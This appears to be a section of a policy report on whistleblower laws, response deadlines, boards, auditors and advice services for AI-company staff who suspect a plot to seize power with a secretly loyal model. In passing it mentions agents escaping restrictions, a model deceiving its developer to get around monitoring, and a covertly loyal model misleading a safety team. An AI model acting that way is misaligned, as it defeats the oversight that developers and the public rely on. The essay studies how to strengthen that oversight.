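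The EU AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, launched an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, but the EU Whistleblower Directive did not protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act until August 2026. An OpenAI employee who saw agents escaping their restrictions in May 2026 could have used the tool but could not have relied on the Directive. Even now, the Directive is of limited use to an engineer in San Francisco, who can send a report to the AI Office from there, because a European court may have no power over a dismissal in California.

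The proposed US Act would fill several of these gaps. It would also make contracts that waive its protections unenforceable. But Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that it would not protect disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups, because legislators had to weigh whistleblowers' interests against companies' trade secrets. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to pass and improve these proposals.

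### Would a covert power grab count?

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a power grab poorly. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* also requires the model to do one of a few specified things, such as helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

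A plotter could gain control of a government without killing anyone. If a chief executive directs the model's attacks, the model arguably has human oversight, and it hasn't evaded its developer's control if it obeys the person who runs the company. One category of critical safety incident comes closer to covering such a plot, because it includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*). A secretly loyal model might deceive the company's safety team in this way, but the company's lawyers could argue that the chief executive had authorized the deception.

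The engineer may do better to report a possible breach of the company's risk framework than a plot. Large AI companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a company that doesn't follow its own faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. If the company committed in its framework to monitoring training runs, switching off the logs may violate state law whatever the motive. The engineer could report this without mentioning a plot or even believing in one.

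That could save weeks. In the earlier example, the engineer knew on the first day that the logs were off but took four weeks to become 80% sure of a plot. This works only if the framework is specific enough to violate. An official might also treat a report about missing logs as a paperwork problem and give it low priority, so the engineer would need to explain why the gap could be serious.

The EU's AI Act is broader. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include foreseeable harm to public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model built to help somebody seize power would pose such a risk. But the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a plot that relied on an unreleased model might fall outside it. The Directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information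 was true and within its scope, so it could still protect an engineer who wrongly thought the Act covered such a plot.

The proposed US Act fits best, because a secret attempt to take control of the state is a danger to national security whether or not it breaks a particular AI law. However, the Act requires the danger to be "substantial and specific", and Bullock and Arnold expect that it would probably not protect reports about highly speculative future harms. A document ordering engineers to build in a secret loyalty would easily qualify, but missing logs and an uneasy feeling might not. The wording could therefore encourage a witness to wait for more evidence before reporting.

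Legal protection also has a weakness specific to plots to seize power. It helps an engineer who reports a plot only after the employer has retaliated, when a court orders the employer to pay or reinstate them, and the case may take years. If the plot succeeds, the plotters may control the courts or ignore them. For the same reason, fines of $1 million are unlikely to deter anyone who expects to end up in charge.

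Most of these laws could still shorten the hesitation stage, because a witness with a clear legal right has less to fear. They could also shorten escalation by naming a safe outside recipient from the start. But retaliation remains hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one could prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company can see this.

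### Response clocks

Once an employee has reported, several laws limit how long the recipient can take to respond.

| Rule | Required response | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EU Directive | Acknowledge the report | 7 days |
| EU Directive | Tell the person what action is planned or taken | 3 months after acknowledgement, or up to 6 for an authority in justified cases |
| SB 53 | Update the employee on an internal report | Every month |
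| SB 53 | Share internal reports with officers and directors | Every quarter |
| SB 53 | Company reports a critical safety incident to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Company reports an incident to the state | 72 hours |

Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) is the source for SB 53's rules on internal reports, and Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* is the source for the law's incident deadlines. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* gives the New York figure.

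The deadlines for replying to employees are long compared with a window of days or weeks. An engineer who reports on 1 August under SB 53 might hear nothing until the end of the month, by which time the plot in the AI Futures Project's story has almost succeeded. A month is close to NAVEX's median of 28 days for closing a case. Under the Directive, a company could acknowledge the report on 8 August and give no substantive answer until 8 November. If the engineer then reported to an authority and waited just as long, the two reports would take about 28 weeks, or 41 if the authority took the full six months.

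Neither SB 53 nor the Directive makes employees wait before reporting outside their company. SB 53 protects a report to the attorney general from the first day, and the Directive lets people go straight to an authority. The deadlines limit how long the recipient of a report can go without responding. They delay employees only if they feel obliged to let the deadlines run out, as some probably would. A federal awards programme might lead people to report outside sooner. It pays only for information that the Justice Department doesn't already have, so Debevoise expects employees to be more likely to report without telling their company first, although a company can still earn leniency by confessing within 120 days of an internal complaint.

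The incident deadlines are much shorter, but they bind the company rather than the witness. They start only when the company discovers an incident, and the plotters may be the ones who decide whether something counts as an incident. These deadlines are most useful when the leaders are honest but slow. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 does not list the office as a recipient of protected employee reports, though the older state law covers reports to government agencies generally.

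Of the four measures, only the Directive sets out when an employee may go to the press. Normally, the employee must first report to an authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and may go public only if no appropriate action follows within three months (or six). Employees can go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They can also do so if a report to the authority would probably bring retaliation or achieve little, for instance because somebody may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer.

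A power grab that is nearly complete seems to meet the first of these exceptions, and a plot that includes officials might meet the second. But the employee has to decide alone whether an exception applies, and a court would review that decision only later. Someone with three weak clues could reasonably fear that a judge would find no imminent danger. An authority that promised to assess such reports within 48 hours could reduce the need to take that risk, but none of these laws requires authorities to make that promise.

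From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly anonymized summary of whistleblower reports under SB 53. These summaries may provide some evidence of how people use these rights. If they included the time between noticing a danger and reporting it, they would be among the few official measurements of that delay.

### Company channels and boards

A good internal channel can shorten hesitation because a witness doesn't have to work out where to go. In mid-2025, five of six frontier AI companies did not publish their whistleblowing policies, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. Publication would let employees read the policy without asking a manager or leaving a record on the company's systems. SB 53 now requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal process and tell covered employees about their rights.

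AI companies name different recipients for staff reports of wrongdoing. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company listed only the human resources department and direct disclosure to an authority. Another also listed the board, the compliance officer, the legal department and an independent third party. Human resources and legal staff usually answer to the chief executive, so an engineer who suspects the chief executive needs a recipient outside the chief executive's control.

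Directors are the obvious people to receive staff reports. In 2024, OpenAI pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). At WorldCom, the fraud was public within two weeks of Cynthia Cooper's report to a director. A board that took reports directly could similarly shorten escalation. It could also speed up the response, since it can suspend an executive or freeze a training run.

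Staff will take concerns to directors only if they can do so safely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the manager who warned OpenAI's board about weak security after the 2023 breach, says human resources gave him an official warning for sharing his memo with the directors. TheZvi's *OpenAI #8* recounts that the company also questioned him about his team's loyalty before dismissing him. This is Aschenbrenner's side of the story, but a colleague who heard it might reasonably hesitate to write to a director.

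The board also needs real power over the chief executive. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. After that, an employee may doubt that a director could stop a popular chief executive for long.

### Outside auditors

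An auditor who already works inside the company could receive reports without these ties to management. The White House accord of September 2026 commits companies to using an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called it "morally binding", so they face no legal penalty for breaking it. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month.

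Auditing could shorten more stages than any other measure here. Auditors might notice missing logs themselves, which would remove the need for a whistleblower. An engineer who was unsure about the cover story could ask an auditor whether a leak inquiry would explain the gap, and so reach a judgment sooner. That conversation might also count as the first external report, which would remove the separate escalation stage.

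The company still hires the auditor and can restrict what the auditor sees. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, excluded the earlier incidents in training. The law also may not protect employees who talk to auditors, because SB 53's list covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues, and probably not reports to an auditor the company hired. After Korbak's dismissal, employees will want to know exactly what they may tell an auditor. A written rule that any employee can share any safety information with the auditor, without asking a manager, would make that clear and could take effect immediately.

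### Advice and escrow services

Third Opinion, a service run by AIWI for insiders who are unsure what they have seen, lets them anonymously ask independent experts a question without disclosing confidential information. The engineer might ask whether security teams ever switch off training logs during a leak inquiry, and for how long. A good answer within two days could replace a week of waiting for the next clue. The service would help less against a cover story that depends on facts only the company knows, because an expert could say that the story was unusual but not that it was false.

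Amber Scorah, Koch's co-author on the commentary about the dismissals, co-founded Psst, a nonprofit that offers legal help and an encrypted digital safe where insiders can leave information. Psst can then look for others with matching concerns, which could shorten the delay for someone unwilling to report first. But if the engineer is one of only three people who know about the plot and the other two are part of it, Psst will find no match, and the engineer should ask for a lawyer's help at once.

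A lawyer can also speed up an outside report by choosing the right recipient and removing details that would identify the client. But the services that offer this help are small, and some companies treat them as opponents. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees about internal reporting channels. An employee who learns of such a letter may conclude that even asking for advice is dangerous. Finding an adviser before anything goes wrong would avoid some of the resulting delay.

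### When the suspects run the channel

SB 53 partly addresses this problem. When an employee accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share the report with that person in its quarterly updates. But the engineer with the missing logs may not know who ordered them switched off, and a report that accuses nobody would still go to all the officers and directors, including the chief executive who gave the order. Even if the engineer names the chief executive, the head of security may also be involved and still receive the report.

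Anonymity gives little protection when few people know about the wrongdoing. Suppose five people know about the logs and three of them are plotters. An anonymous internal report would leave the plotters with two suspects. They could move both to other teams that afternoon, delete the remaining records and reply to the report with a promise of an update next month. The engineer who made the report would lose access to the evidence and have no proof of retaliation.

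Reporting internally is therefore much riskier here than in an ordinary case, where the manager is usually innocent and might fix the problem. The engineer could instead report first to the attorney general or the AI Office, both of which can receive a report before anyone at the company knows. If the engineer still wanted to give honest managers a chance to explain, it would be safer to ask them about the logs after the external report had arrived, without mentioning a plot.
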